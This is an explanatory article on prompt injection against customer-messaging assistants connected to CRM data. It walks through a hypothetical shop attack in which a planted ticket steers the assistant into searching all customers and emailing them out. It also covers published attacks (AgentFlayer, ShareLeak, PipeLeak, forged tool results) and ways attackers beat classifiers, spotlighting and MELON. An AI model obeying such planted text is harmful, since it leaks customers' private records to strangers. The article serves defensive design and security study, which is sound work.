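# Prompt injection and tool allowlists in AI assistants with access to customer data

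## What are a customer messaging assistant, a tool allowlist and prompt injection?

A customer messaging assistant is a language model that answers messages from a company's customers and can call tools, which are functions that look up an order, change an address or pay out a refund. Companies connect these assistants to their customer relationship management (CRM) system, the database of customers, leads and cases, so that the assistants can answer questions about specific orders. Attackers can exploit this connection through prompt injection, which is text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction, against the wishes of whoever deployed it. The injected text can cause the model to use its tools to open, change or send someone else's records. A common safeguard is the tool allowlist, a list of the tools a model may call, with all others refused.

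In this hypothetical example, an online shop has 200,000 customer records and an assistant with eight tools. `get_profile`, `list_orders` and `get_ticket` fetch a customer's details, orders and earlier support cases. `search_customers` finds people by name or email address. `issue_refund` pays money back, `change_email` changes the email address on an account, `send_email` sends email to any address, and `reply` posts an answer in the chat window. Customer 1041 has logged in and opened a chat.

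### One harmless request, step by step

Customer 1041 types "where is my order?"

1. The shop's software assembles the input for the model. It starts with the system prompt, in which the shop has written the assistant's task and rules, adds a description of each tool and its arguments, notes that customer 1041 has logged in, and ends with the customer's message.
2. The model produces a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments. Here it names `list_orders` and the customer number 1041.
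3. The execution layer, which is the ordinary software between the model and the data interfaces, picks up the request. It checks that the shop offers a tool of that name and that the argument has the right form, then runs the query.
4. The database returns one order, shipped on Monday and due on Thursday. The software adds this tool result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
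5. The model proposes a second call, `reply`, with a sentence about Thursday's delivery as the argument. The execution layer posts the sentence in the chat window. The model asks for nothing further, and the loop ends.

The model does not run tools itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, calls the arrangement a contract in which the model emits a request, the developer's code carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model receives a tool's description and results, but never its code. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop for that company's models. Its example tools include fetching the account details for a given user ID and refunding a lost order, so the shop is an ordinary case.

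The software knew the number 1041 from the login at step 1, but the value that the database received at step 3 was text the model had generated. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) builds on the fact that the arguments of a tool call are model output, which everything in the model's input can influence. In a harmless conversation the number in the call matches the number from the login, but nothing in the five steps ensures this. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that their code already has, and gives as an example a refund function that takes no order number because the code supplies it. The guide presents this as a way to take work off the model, but for a shop with 200,000 records it is also a security measure.

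### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

At step 1 the shop's software still keeps the shop's words separate from the customer's. The model receives them as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and continues that sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used library of open models, shows how software takes a list of messages, each with a label such as "system" or "user", and writes them out one after another with special marker tokens in between. Developers choose their own markers, and the guide shows two chat models built on the same base model that use different ones. The markers are a convention that each model learns in training.

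Developers intend this convention to tell the model which text has more authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that system text is meant to outrank the user's messages, and that the model should treat tool results as information, not as instructions. But the model receives the marker and the text it labels through the same channel, and has to infer the text's rank from what it reads. No separate mechanism prevents the model from giving a customer's message more authority than a customer should have.

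People who work in web security will recognise this pattern from SQL injection, but may draw the wrong lesson from it. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's input into a query, and if the visitor has typed a fragment of SQL where the site expected a surname, the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the query with an empty slot, the database fixes the query's structure, and anything then put in the slot is treated only as a value. If a visitor types an entire SQL command there, the database searches for a customer with that text as a surname.

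In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. A database engine handles queries and values differently by design, whereas a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can make attacks harder by training models to favour the system prompt or by marking untrusted passages, but David C argues that these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection.

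That argument is based on how present models work and does not prove anything about future ones, and the post hedges accordingly. Its practical advice does not depend on the stronger claim. A designer who cannot rule out a successful injection should assume that an attacker may get direct use of every tool the model has, and should focus on ordinary software that limits what those tools can do.

### Direct and indirect injection

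Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, define the two routes by which hostile text reaches a model. Direct injection is in the input that someone submits to the model, usually in the chat. Indirect injection is in content that the model reads later, such as an email, a web page, a file or a tool result.

In the shop, customer 1041 attempts a direct injection by posing as a supervisor who needs to see customer 2077's orders. An indirect attacker doesn't need to open a chat. The attacker writes an instruction in the contact form, and the software files it as a ticket. A week later, the assistant opens that ticket with `get_ticket` while helping another customer, and the instruction enters the model's input as a tool result without that customer knowing.

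*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) is an early statement of indirect prompt injection. It observed that earlier work had assumed the attacker was the user, and showed that an outsider with no access to the model could steer it through text it was likely to retrieve. The paper demonstrated this on Bing's GPT-4 chat, among other systems, and compared processing retrieved text to running code of unknown origin. It also distinguished passive delivery, where hostile text waits on a page until a search retrieves it, from active delivery, where the attacker sends the text, for instance by email. A shop's contact form is a channel for active delivery that the shop has opened to the public.

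Direct and indirect injection are harder to tell apart in customer service than in most uses of a language model, because customers write much of what the records contain, such as names, delivery notes and complaints. For example, customer 1041 can type a hostile instruction into a delivery note today and ask the assistant about the delivery tomorrow. The assistant then receives the instruction in a tool result, even though the person in the chat wrote it.

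With direct injection, the distinction between data and instructions is also less clear. "Where is my order?" is a request, and the shop wants the model to act on it. If the model never acted on customers' text, the assistant would have nothing to do. The shop needs the model to act only on requests that customer 1041 has a right to make. Whether the customer has that right depends on facts about accounts, so the model cannot determine it from the wording of the message, however well it reads.

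### The confused deputy

"Confused deputy" is an older computer security term for a program that someone manipulates into misusing its authority. *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper by Hardy, tells the "nearly true" story of a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing file.

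The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user's and its own, with no way to state which one a given write relied on. He could not blame the code that wrote the debugging output, because it was correct when written and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission.

Companies often put a messaging assistant in the same position by running it under a service account, a shared identity that software uses to call a data interface, usually with access to all customers' records. Suppose customer 1041's claim to be a supervisor works, and the model proposes `get_profile` with the number 2077. The execution layer forwards the call, and the CRM returns the profile because the request is well formed and comes from an authorised account. The attack requires no stolen password,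 and parameterising the query to prevent SQL injection would not stop it, since 2077 is a valid value. Customer 1041 could not have opened that record on the shop's website, but the service account has access to it, and the customer's text determined which record the model requested.

Baig and colleagues put the size of the exposure into a formula. They write about software that many client businesses share (in their running example, hotels), but it carries over if one reads "customer" for "hotel". Let E(p) be the set of customers whose records the account p may read, and Rows(t) the records of customer t. Then a single successful injection can reach

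Reachable(p) = the union of Rows(t) over all t in E(p).

E(p) has 200,000 members for the shop's service account and one for an account that can read only customer 1041's records. The formula does not include the model, so a model that resists injection better lowers the chance that an attack works but does not change what a successful attack can reach.

Hardy's remedy was to use capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a resource and authorise its use. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, its user would hand it another for the debugging output, and a bare file name would open nothing. David C thinks designers can fix classical deputies in ways like this, but that a language model is "inherently confusable". Baig and colleagues agree, because the remedy requires a deputy that can tell an instruction from data. The objection holds for a model with both a broad capability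 and a narrow one, since injected text could lead it to use the broad one. It is much weaker if the conversation gives the model no broad capability, which is close to what Baig and colleagues go on to build.

### Which tools, and whose records

The general rule behind such designs is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credits it to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency and states that a program should have the least privilege it needs to get its job done. To answer "where is my order?", the assistant needs one tool to read orders, one to reply, and the records of one customer, but it has eight tools and access to 200,000 records.

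An assistant can have access to too many functions or too much data, and each excess needs its own control. The tool allowlist specifies which functions the model may call. The sample code in OpenAI's guide includes a minimal version, which compares the name in each proposed call with the known functions and raises an error if none match. Data scope is the set of records and fields that an allowed tool can reach in a given conversation. It includes fields because a question about a parcel may require the customer's delivery address but rarely their date of birth.

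The shop could cut the allowlist for delivery questions to `get_profile`, `list_orders`, `get_ticket` and `reply`, and separately limit the data scope to customer 1041's records. The allowlist would then stop the assistant from calling any other tool when it handles a delivery question, while the data scope would stop it from accessing other customers' records through the tools it still has.

| Proposed call | Allowlist only | Data scope only | Both |
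|---|---|---|---|
| `list_orders` for customer 1041 | runs | runs | runs |
| `list_orders` for customer 2077 | runs | stopped | stopped |
| `issue_refund` on 1041's own order | stopped | runs | stopped |
| `reply`, promising 1041 a discount the shop never approved | runs | runs | runs |

Companies can easily miss the problem in the second row. `list_orders` has to be on the list because customers often ask about their orders. An allowlist that compares only names would allow the call, and an attacker could repeat it for every number from 1 to 200,000. The third row shows the reverse problem. Even a perfect data scope doesn't stop customer 1041 from persuading the assistant to give an undeserved refund on their own order. Neither control checks what the assistant writes.

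Least privilege is also harder to apply to a messaging assistant than to a compiler, whose job is known in advance. When a chat opens, the shop does not know whether the customer wants a delivery date or a refund. A short allowlist means turning some customers away, but every tool the shop adds to handle other reasonable requests is also available to an attacker.

### A stranger in the user's seat

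Much of the research on prompt injection addresses a different situation. For example, an honest employee asks an assistant to summarise a mailbox, and the danger comes from the emails. In their threat model, Girrens and Wang explicitly assume that the user's query is trustworthy and represents the task the assistant has authority to perform, and they exclude attacks from the user's own prompt. The usual ranking of roles suits this situation because it places the user above tool results.

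In the shop, the person in the "user" role is a stranger to the company and may be the attacker. The login shows which account is writing but not the intentions of the person using it, and anyone with an email address can open an account. A defence that carries out the user's request and ignores everything in the tickets would protect customer 1041 from hostile tickets, but it would do little to protect customer 2077 from customer 1041. Baig and colleagues start from a harsher premise that suits the shop better. They assume that the attacker may be the user, may hold a valid account with few rights, and may control every tool call the model proposes. Their design has to keep the records separate even under those conditions.

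David C passes on a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. While the assistant reads customer 1041's messages, it should be able to do only what 1041 could do when logged in to the website. The rule becomes more restrictive once other people's text comes in. If 1041 asks where a parcel went and the ticket contains a note from a courier, who has no rights over any account, then strictly the assistant should lose access to 1041's orders as soon as it has read the note, even though it may need them to answer.

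## How does a customer's text come to steer a tool call?

Besides chat messages, the assistant reads forms, names, notes, files and old tickets, and any of these can carry an injection. It matters who writes the text and who later causes the model to read it. A chat user does both, but an employee or another customer often triggers an injection placed in a form or ticket.

### Entry points

| Entry point | Who writes the text | What causes the model to read it |
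|---|---|---|
| Chat message | the person in the chat | sending the message |
| Email to the support address | anyone who knows the address | the email's arrival, if the assistant answers the inbox on its own |
| Contact form or lead form | anyone, usually without logging in | the submission itself, or an employee who later asks about it |
| Name, address or order note | the account holder | a `get_profile` or `list_orders` call that returns the field |
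| Attachment | whoever made the file | a request that requires the file's contents |
| Old ticket | a customer, or an outsider who filled in a form | a `get_ticket` call, perhaps months later |
| Search box | the person searching, or whoever sent them a ready-made search link | running the search |
| Conversation history | normally the shop's software, but sometimes the customer's own device | every new message, because the software sends the history again |

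An attacker in the chat sees each answer within seconds, so they can quickly reword an attempt that fails. The security company Tenable attacked an agent (a model that can call tools) built with Microsoft Copilot Studio, a product for making agents without writing code. In Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), a simple injection was enough to obtain credit card data and book a trip for $0. An attacker can also spread an instruction over several messages that each look harmless. Capsule Security, a start-up that sells monitoring for agents, documented attacks of this kind, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026). A filter that examines one message at a time misses these attacks because no single message contains the whole instruction.

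An attacker who plants text in a record doesn't quickly see how the model responds, and the entry point limits whose conversations the text can reach. If customer 1041 hides an instruction in an order note, the model normally reads it only in conversations about account 1041. But if an employee asks the assistant to go through all of yesterday's order notes, the model reads the instruction while working for someone with much wider access. A contact form can let an outsider choose whose ticket history the text ends up in, if the form asks for an email address and the shop's software files the message under the matching account. Contact forms also tend to have a large free-text field, while a 60-character name field has room for little more than a short command.

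Attachments also let an attacker hide text from people. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* covers research by Zenity, another company that sells security for agents, in which documents with invisible instructions led ChatGPT to send out data. Zenity also used manipulated tickets in Jira, a system for tracking software tasks, to obtain API keys (passwords that programs use) through the coding assistant Cursor. A customer who forwards a supplier's PDF to the shop could deliver an instruction without seeing it.

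When a company puts a language model behind a search box, the search text becomes model input. This is easy to overlook because for decades search boxes only matched words against an index. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes the problem in Microsoft's Copilot Enterprise Search, which employees use to search company emails, meetings and files. The search page's web address contains the query, and the model both searches for the query and follows it as an instruction. An attacker can therefore put an instruction in a link, and when an employee clicks the link, the model follows the instruction with the employee's access.

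### An attack on the shop from start to finish

Suppose an outsider wants the shop's customer list. They begin with reconnaissance, which means finding out what tools and rules the assistant has. They open an ordinary account and ask what the assistant can help with. It answers that it can look up orders, email a copy of an invoice, and find an account if the customer has forgotten which address they used. The attacker now knows that one tool searches customers and another sends email. They can also learn from refusals. If the assistant declines a refund because no courier has reported the parcel lost, the attacker learns that a courier's loss report would satisfy the refund rule.

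*From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) illustrates this method with Varda, a fictional travel agent. Amit is a researcher at Akamai, which sells web and security services. Varda has nine tools for flights, payments and email, on three servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. The attacker makes borderline requests, notes how Varda words its refusals, and asks what steps it follows before a refund. The answers often paraphrase the system prompt. Documentation, error messages and response metadata can then reveal the exact names of the tools and their arguments.

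Amit compares an attack without reconnaissance to typing random SQL characters into a web form. After reconnaissance, the attacker can write text that looks like something the system was built to handle. Varda is invented, so the post illustrates the method but doesn't measure how often it works.

The shop could instruct the model to keep its tools secret, but a useful assistant has to tell customers what it can do for them. Amit describes the attacker as thinking like someone who holds a key to every tool and considers which calls to combine.

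The attacker then plants the text through the shop's contact form, entering customer 1041's email address, which is on a mailing list leaked years ago. The message begins as a complaint about a late parcel. Further down, a passage written like an internal procedure describes searching for customers and sending the results to an outside address. The shop's software matches the email address to the customer's account and files the message under 1041. Nothing else happens until customer 1041 comes back and asks whether anyone has dealt with their complaint.

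1. The model proposes `get_ticket`. The execution layer returns customer 1041's real complaint together with the attacker's message, and the software adds both to the conversation.
2. The model follows the planted passage as part of its job and proposes `search_customers` with a term that matches a great many people. The service account may read all 200,000 records, so the CRM returns a long list.
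3. The model proposes `send_email`, with the attacker's address as one argument and the list as another. The execution layer finds a known tool and arguments of the right form, and sends the email.
4. The model proposes `reply` and tells customer 1041 that a colleague is looking into the complaint.

The assistant ran the same loop as when it told customer 1041 about Thursday's delivery, but with four calls instead of two. The execution layer applied the same checks, and every call passed. Customer 1041 received a sensible answer and so has no reason to report anything.

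The attack could have failed at several points. The model might have ignored the passage, the search might have returned only one record, or the email tool might have accepted only the address on 1041's account. How the data gets back to the attacker depends on where the attacker's text entered. An attacker who plants text in a form can't see customer 1041's chat window, so they need a channel out of the conversation. If the attacker is in the chat, `reply` delivers the data directly to them. Removing `send_email` would therefore stop the first attacker here but not the second.

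### Forged conversation history

Amit's attacker wants a confirmed flight without paying for it. During reconnaissance, the attacker learns that Varda must not confirm a booking unless a successful payment is on record, and that the booking tool needs a transaction number, which normally comes from the payment tool. Varda looks for this payment in the current conversation. The attacker can therefore add an invented payment result to the conversation without breaking into the payment system. The model finds what looks like a completed payment and books the flight.

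A customer could add such a result in two ways. The first is to type a message that imitates the format of a tool result. This exploits the weakness Ye and colleagues described, that a model infers a text's rank from what it reads. The second is to edit the conversation history, which is possible if the shop's app stores it on the customer's phone and sends it back with every new message. The customer could insert a fake tool result, or a fake assistant message that promises a refund.

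The edited version is harder for a model to detect than a typed imitation. The shop's server takes the forged entry from the app, labels it as a tool result and passes it to the model inside genuine markers. Training the model to tell the roles apart better would not help, because the forged entry has the same label as a real tool result. The shop can prevent this by storing the history on its own server and accepting only the new message from the customer's device.

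Server-side storage doesn't stop the typed imitation, so the tools need their own check. Amit recommends that every back-end tool validate its inputs independently, for example by confirming that a transaction number exists in the payment database. In the shop, `issue_refund` would look up the returned parcel in the warehouse records before paying. A forged conversation could still lead the model to propose the refund, but the tool would reject it because the warehouse has no record of the parcel.

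### Zenity's copy of a customer-service agent

The public evidence for complete attacks consists largely of demonstrations by companies that sell security products and have a commercial reason to present the danger as large. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack on a copy of an agent that McKinsey & Co had built in Copilot Studio. Microsoft had shown the original on its YouTube channel as an example of what the product could do. The agent read incoming customer emails, looked up missing details and forwarded each request to the right employee. Any email to its inbox could start it, regardless of the sender.

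The researchers first sent emails that led the agent to disclose its tools and the names of its knowledge sources, the files it consults for answers. In another email, they asked by name for the contents of one of those files, a table of the employees responsible for customer accounts. The agent emailed back the whole table, which had only about ten rows. Zenity estimates that the agent could leak about 100 rows at a time.

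The researchers had also connected their copy to Salesforce, a CRM. In the last step, they sent an email that told the agent how to use its tool for retrieving Salesforce records and where to send the results. The agent replied with full customer records. No employee opened, clicked or approved anything, which is why the researchers call it a zero-click attack. The attacker could both send instructions and receive data by email, and each reply supplied the details for the next attempt.

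Zenity writes of exfiltrating the "entire" CRM, but its account describes dozens of records, as many as would fit in one email. An attacker could presumably get more by sending more emails. Mitchell (2025), in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, adds that the researchers used a Salesforce sandbox, a separate environment for testing, so the attack may not have exposed any real customer. Still, the experiment establishes that an agent with this design, running on the actual Copilot Studio platform, could pass customer records to a stranger who had sent it a few emails. It doesn't show whether anyone attacked McKinsey's own agent, which drew its customer data from several other databases.

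Office 365 IT Pros, an independent commentator on Microsoft's office software, is generally suspicious of security researchers' reports because it thinks so many overstate their findings. Its *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) still calls this one "sobering reading" for companies that plan to introduce such agents.

Zenity reported the behaviour to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft, which rated the severity as critical, confirmed the behaviour in March, issued a fix on 24 April and paid an $8,000 reward. Microsoft did not explain the fix in detail, but Zenity concluded from its own tests that the fix is mainly a classifier, a program that recognises and blocks likely injections. The emails from the demonstration no longer work. Zenity argues that an attacker could get past the classifier with different wording, although its account includes no example of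 a reworded email that succeeded.

Zenity also warned that more than 3,500 public-facing agents remained open to similar attacks. Mitchell repeats the number without explaining how Zenity arrived at it. Zenity advises specifying which email addresses may start an agent. That suits an agent that works for a known group of employees or partners, but it would be of little use to the shop, because its customers write from 200,000 addresses and attackers can register as customers.

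### Two public forms: ShareLeak and PipeLeak

On 15 April 2026, Capsule Security published two attacks that began with a form: ShareLeak, on Copilot Studio, and PipeLeak, on Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building agents. Capsule announced $7 million of funding the same day, and VentureBeat reported that the timing was deliberate. Capsule sells a product that checks an agent's tool calls before they run, so publishing the attacks also helped advertise it.

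ShareLeak used a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents and lists within a company. The attacker entered text in an ordinary field, such as the comments field, and made part of it resemble a system message. In Capsule's test, Copilot Studio joined the comment directly to the agent's instructions, and no software between the form and the model cleaned the input. The agent followed the attacker's text, took customer data from the SharePoint lists it could access, and emailed it to an outside address through Outlook. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that the data included names, addresses and phone numbers.

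Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on 5 December, fixed it on 15 January 2026 and gave it a number in the CVE catalogue, the public register of known security flaws. Microsoft rates its severity at 7.5 out of 10 in the entry for CVE-2026-21520, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). The entry classifies the attack as simple to carry out over a network, without a login or any action by another person. Customers did not have to install the fix because Copilot Studio runs on Microsoft's servers.

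Microsoft classifies the flaw as command injection, in which software fails to neutralise special characters in a command. This is the closest traditional category, but its remedy works no better for language models than the remedy for SQL injection does. Capsule called it "highly unusual" to assign a CVE number to a prompt injection in this kind of product. The number helps security teams track the flaw, but the fix closes only one path into the model and doesn't remove the general weakness.

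PipeLeak needed an employee to trigger it. The attacker filled in a public lead form, which required no login. Companies use these forms to collect the details of possible customers, or "leads". When an employee later asked the agent to review the lead, the agent treated the attacker's text as part of the task. It called a function named `GetLeadsInformation` to retrieve CRM data, then emailed the data to an outside address. The employee saw no sign that data had left the company. Researchers at another firm, Noma, had already used the same kind of entry point in an attack called ForcedLeak. In that attack, an employee's routine question about new leads caused the agent to act on text in a form's description field (The Hacker News, 2025).

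Both functions that the PipeLeak agent called were part of its normal work, so an allowlist that checked only tool names would have allowed both calls. The attacker had changed which records the agent retrieved and where it sent them.

Capsule also found that one form submission could yield many leads at once. Naor Paz, the company's chief executive, told VentureBeat that the agent "would just continue to leak all the CRM" and that the testers never reached a limit. Neither VentureBeat nor CSO Online reports how many records the agent sent. The test therefore supports the claim that Capsule encountered no limit, but it does not demonstrate that an attacker can empty a large database from a single form.

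Paz attributes both attacks to the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to communicate with the outside world. The shop's assistant has all three by design. `get_profile` opens private data, `get_ticket` brings in outsiders' text, and `send_email` can reach any address. A company can't forbid this combination in customer service, where the assistant exists to discuss private records with people outside the company, but it can reduce how much of each is present in any one conversation.

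Salesforce acknowledged the injection but told Capsule that the way the data left was "configuration-specific". It pointed to an optional setting under which a person approves the agent's actions, but Capsule disputes the value of this remedy. According to the news site Claw Times, a Salesforce spokesperson later told VentureBeat that the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and had turned on approval by default for actions that send email. CISO Whisperer's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* also treats both flaws as fixed. When Capsule disclosed PipeLeak, Salesforce had not assigned it a CVE number or published an advisory about it.

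### Did the data leave despite a warning?

VentureBeat and CSO Online both report that, during Capsule's testing, Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious but the agent sent the data anyway. Neither article describes a successful attack after Microsoft repaired ShareLeak on 15 January, although VentureBeat's headline gives the impression that data continued to leak after the repair.

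Other publications have turned this into a stronger claim. Claw Times says Microsoft's fix did not fully prevent the leak, but the VentureBeat and CSO Online reports it cites don't support that. *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, says that someone exploited the flaws "in practice" and that data leaked despite the patches. The monitor labels this text as AI-generated.

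The known leaks took place in Capsule's tests, and the available records show no attacks that used the flaw. On 24 January 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added a note to Microsoft's CVE entry that listed no known exploitation. STAR Labs (2026) credits Capsule with the discovery, links to no public attack code, and includes an August 2026 estimate that put the chance of exploitation in the following 30 days at about 1.4%. Someone may still have used the flaw before January, since a company might not notice its agent sending an email that the agent had permission to send.

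Only Capsule's account supports the narrower claim that the agent sent data after a safety mechanism had raised a warning. The claim is plausible, because a company can install a system that detects suspicious requests without one that blocks them. VentureBeat adds that the data loss prevention system, software that looks for sensitive data on its way out, did not react either. The agent had sent the email through a legitimate Outlook action, which the system treated as authorised. For the shop, the lesson would be to make sure that a warning stops the tool call, since a warning that is only logged may help an investigator the next morning but won't keep the attacker from getting the list.

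### A search field with weaker checks than the chat

In July 2026, Rein Security reported on an unnamed large retailer's shopping assistant, which was already in public use, unlike the copy that Zenity had built for itself. The assistant helped shoppers find and compare products, and a preliminary check tried to limit conversations to shopping. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*, the researchers found that the retailer applied this check more strictly to the chat than to the app's ordinary search field. Text they entered in the search field could bypass the check and still reach the assistant.

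The researchers started with the product comparison feature, which could retrieve content from other websites, and used it to bring in text from a page they controlled. They then studied how the app handled searches and got the assistant to disclose internal instructions and information about its tools. With those details they prepared an input that, they say, ran code of their choosing on the system behind the assistant. Rein counts the discovery of Google Maps keys in the app's network traffic as a fifth stage. That is a separate weakness, because finding the keys requires no injection and they would be just as exposed if the retailer had no assistant.

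The researchers ran the Android app in an emulator, a program that imitates a phone, and used common testing tools to decrypt the app's traffic. Rein emphasises that this needed no privileged access. Anyone who can inspect an app's requests on their own device can usually alter them too, so the shop should treat everything its app sends, including any stored conversation, as text the customer may have written.

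The evidence is harder to check than in the Microsoft case. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because the retailer is unnamed, there is no CVE entry, and the most serious claim, that the researchers could run their own code, comes only from Rein. Rein states that it changed no production systems and accessed no user data beyond its own test session, so it did not show that the assistant would hand over another customer's records. It also used the findings to argue for monitoring what an agent does between input and output, and against products that inspect only the text entering and leaving the model. The more modest finding, the difference between the two input fields, is easier to believe, because separate teams often build a shop's search and its chat, and a check added to one does not automatically cover the other.

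Rein told the retailer about the flaws on 13 March 2026, one day after finding them. When it published the report on 16 July, it said the retailer had still not fixed them. It withheld the retailer's name for legal reasons.

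## How reliably can models and filters resist injected instructions?

Zenity concluded that Microsoft had responded to its attack mainly with a classifier. Such filters are one of three defences that act on the text itself. Developers can also train the model to rank instructions by source, and the shop can mark the passages that outsiders wrote. Each defence lowers the share of attacks that succeed. But researchers have measured success rates of about 1% and over 95% against the same defence, depending mainly on the attacker's effort.

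### Training the model to rank instructions

Models learn the ranking of system text, user messages and tool results through instruction-hierarchy training. The developer gives the model inputs in which two sources conflict and rewards answers that follow the higher-ranked source. For the shop, an example might pair a system prompt that limits the assistant to the customer's own account with a ticket that asks for everyone's accounts.

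*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes two published methods for training models to resist injected instructions. StruQ combines a structured input format with extra training, so that the model learns which part holds instructions and which holds data. SecAlign trains the model to prefer answers that follow the legitimate instruction over answers that follow the injected one. Both methods need access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a shop that rents a model from a developer can't apply them. They can also make the model less useful. In the paper's tests on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, SecAlign cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 15.5% to 1.5%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 59.8% to 48.1%.

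The main weakness is that the model learns from the attacks it sees in training. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, trained a second language model to write attacks on StruQ, and that model succeeded in every case they tried. Most of the successful attacks imitated a system prompt. One claimed that the software expected the answer to start with a "validation token", which was the word the attacker wanted.

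Image recognition researchers had already run into this problem. Training image models on a fixed set of attacks did not protect them from new ones. Training them on fresh attacks, continually generated against the current model, did help, at least against attacks of the same type. OpenAI now does something similar with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it uses in training. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the flagship model OpenAI released in September, credits this approach with making Astra OpenAI's most resistant model so far.

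A strict ranking can also be wrong. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to log in to a website. The site emails a code with instructions to enter it on a confirmation page, and an agent that ignored every instruction in an email could not finish logging in. The shop's tickets contain similar notes, such as a colleague's request to phone the customer before sending a replacement. The model has to decide which of these notes to follow, and an attacker can write a passage that looks like one of them.

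### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting, which requires no training, uses software to put markers around untrusted passages and a prompt that tells the model to treat the marked text as data. Microsoft combines it with hardened system prompts and a filter called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. A related technique, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model working on that request.

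Attackers can get around sandwiching by presenting their own task as part of the user's. In one successful attack, Nasr and colleagues wrote in the injected text that company policy required a credential check before the request could go ahead. The "check" was to invite an outsider to the company's Slack workspace. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this, because the injected task looks like a step towards fulfilling it.

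Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, explain why marking cannot guarantee anything. Let q be the probability that the hostile content is still visible to the model after the defence has done its work. Let p_open be the probability of a violation when it is visible, and p_closed the probability when it is not, for instance because the model happens to invent the same forbidden action. The total risk is then

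R = q × p_open + (1 − q) × p_closed.

Markers leave the hostile text in place, so q stays at 1 and the risk equals p_open. They may make the model less likely to obey, but the result still depends on the model. Training also works by lowering p_open. A filter that removes the text before the model reads it lowers q. If ordinary software then checks each proposed action and misses a share r of the forbidden ones, the risk that a forbidden action runs falls to at most r × R. Alpay and Alpay ran their experiments on two very small models, but the formula is basic probability and does not depend on the model's size.

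In the shop, marking suits tickets better than chat, because the assistant has to act on what customer 1041 writes.

### Detectors and guardrail models

A detector is a separate program, usually a smaller model, that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It can screen the main model's input or output. Detectors are popular because companies can add one without changing the main model. The commercial and open detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested were mostly small language models trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks.

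Models and filters struggle with injections that resemble ordinary business text. One that got past a detector described a new company policy requiring staff to log every calendar change by deleting a certain tracking file. Only a reader who knew the company's policies would have reason to suspect it. A detector strict enough to block it would also block many legitimate notes.

MELON, a more elaborate detector, checks behaviour instead of wording. It runs the model once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call probably came from the tool results, not the user, so MELON raises an alarm. Nasr and colleagues defeated it with an injection that told the model to ignore the injected instructions if it was writing a summary, so the hostile call appeared only in the first run. This attack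 succeeded 95% of the time, and an attacker who knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time.

Developers also combine filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. Some products add a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic points out that an attack has to defeat both. If each missed 10% of attacks and their misses were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. But an injection that resembles normal business text may fool both. Nasr and colleagues still found successful attacks when they combined several detectors.

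### A guardrail that let a lead form through

PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration in OpenAI Agent Builder via MCP* shows a guardrail failing in a setting close to the shop's. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI suppliers, built a sales workflow in Agent Builder, OpenAI's tool for assembling agents with little or no code. One agent read submissions from a Google form, another fetched the past week's new leads and contacts from Salesforce, and a third received both outputs and could send email through Gmail.

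The researchers then filled in the form, posing as a business partner who had signed a confidentiality agreement and was finalising a deal. The third agent emailed the Salesforce records to the attacker's address.

They repeated the attack with OpenAI's Guardrail block placed just before the third agent. The block used a language model (GPT-4.1 mini by default) to check the incoming data for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. It would stop the workflow if the model was at least 70% confident that it had found one. The block returned "passed", and the hostile text went on to the agent that could send email.

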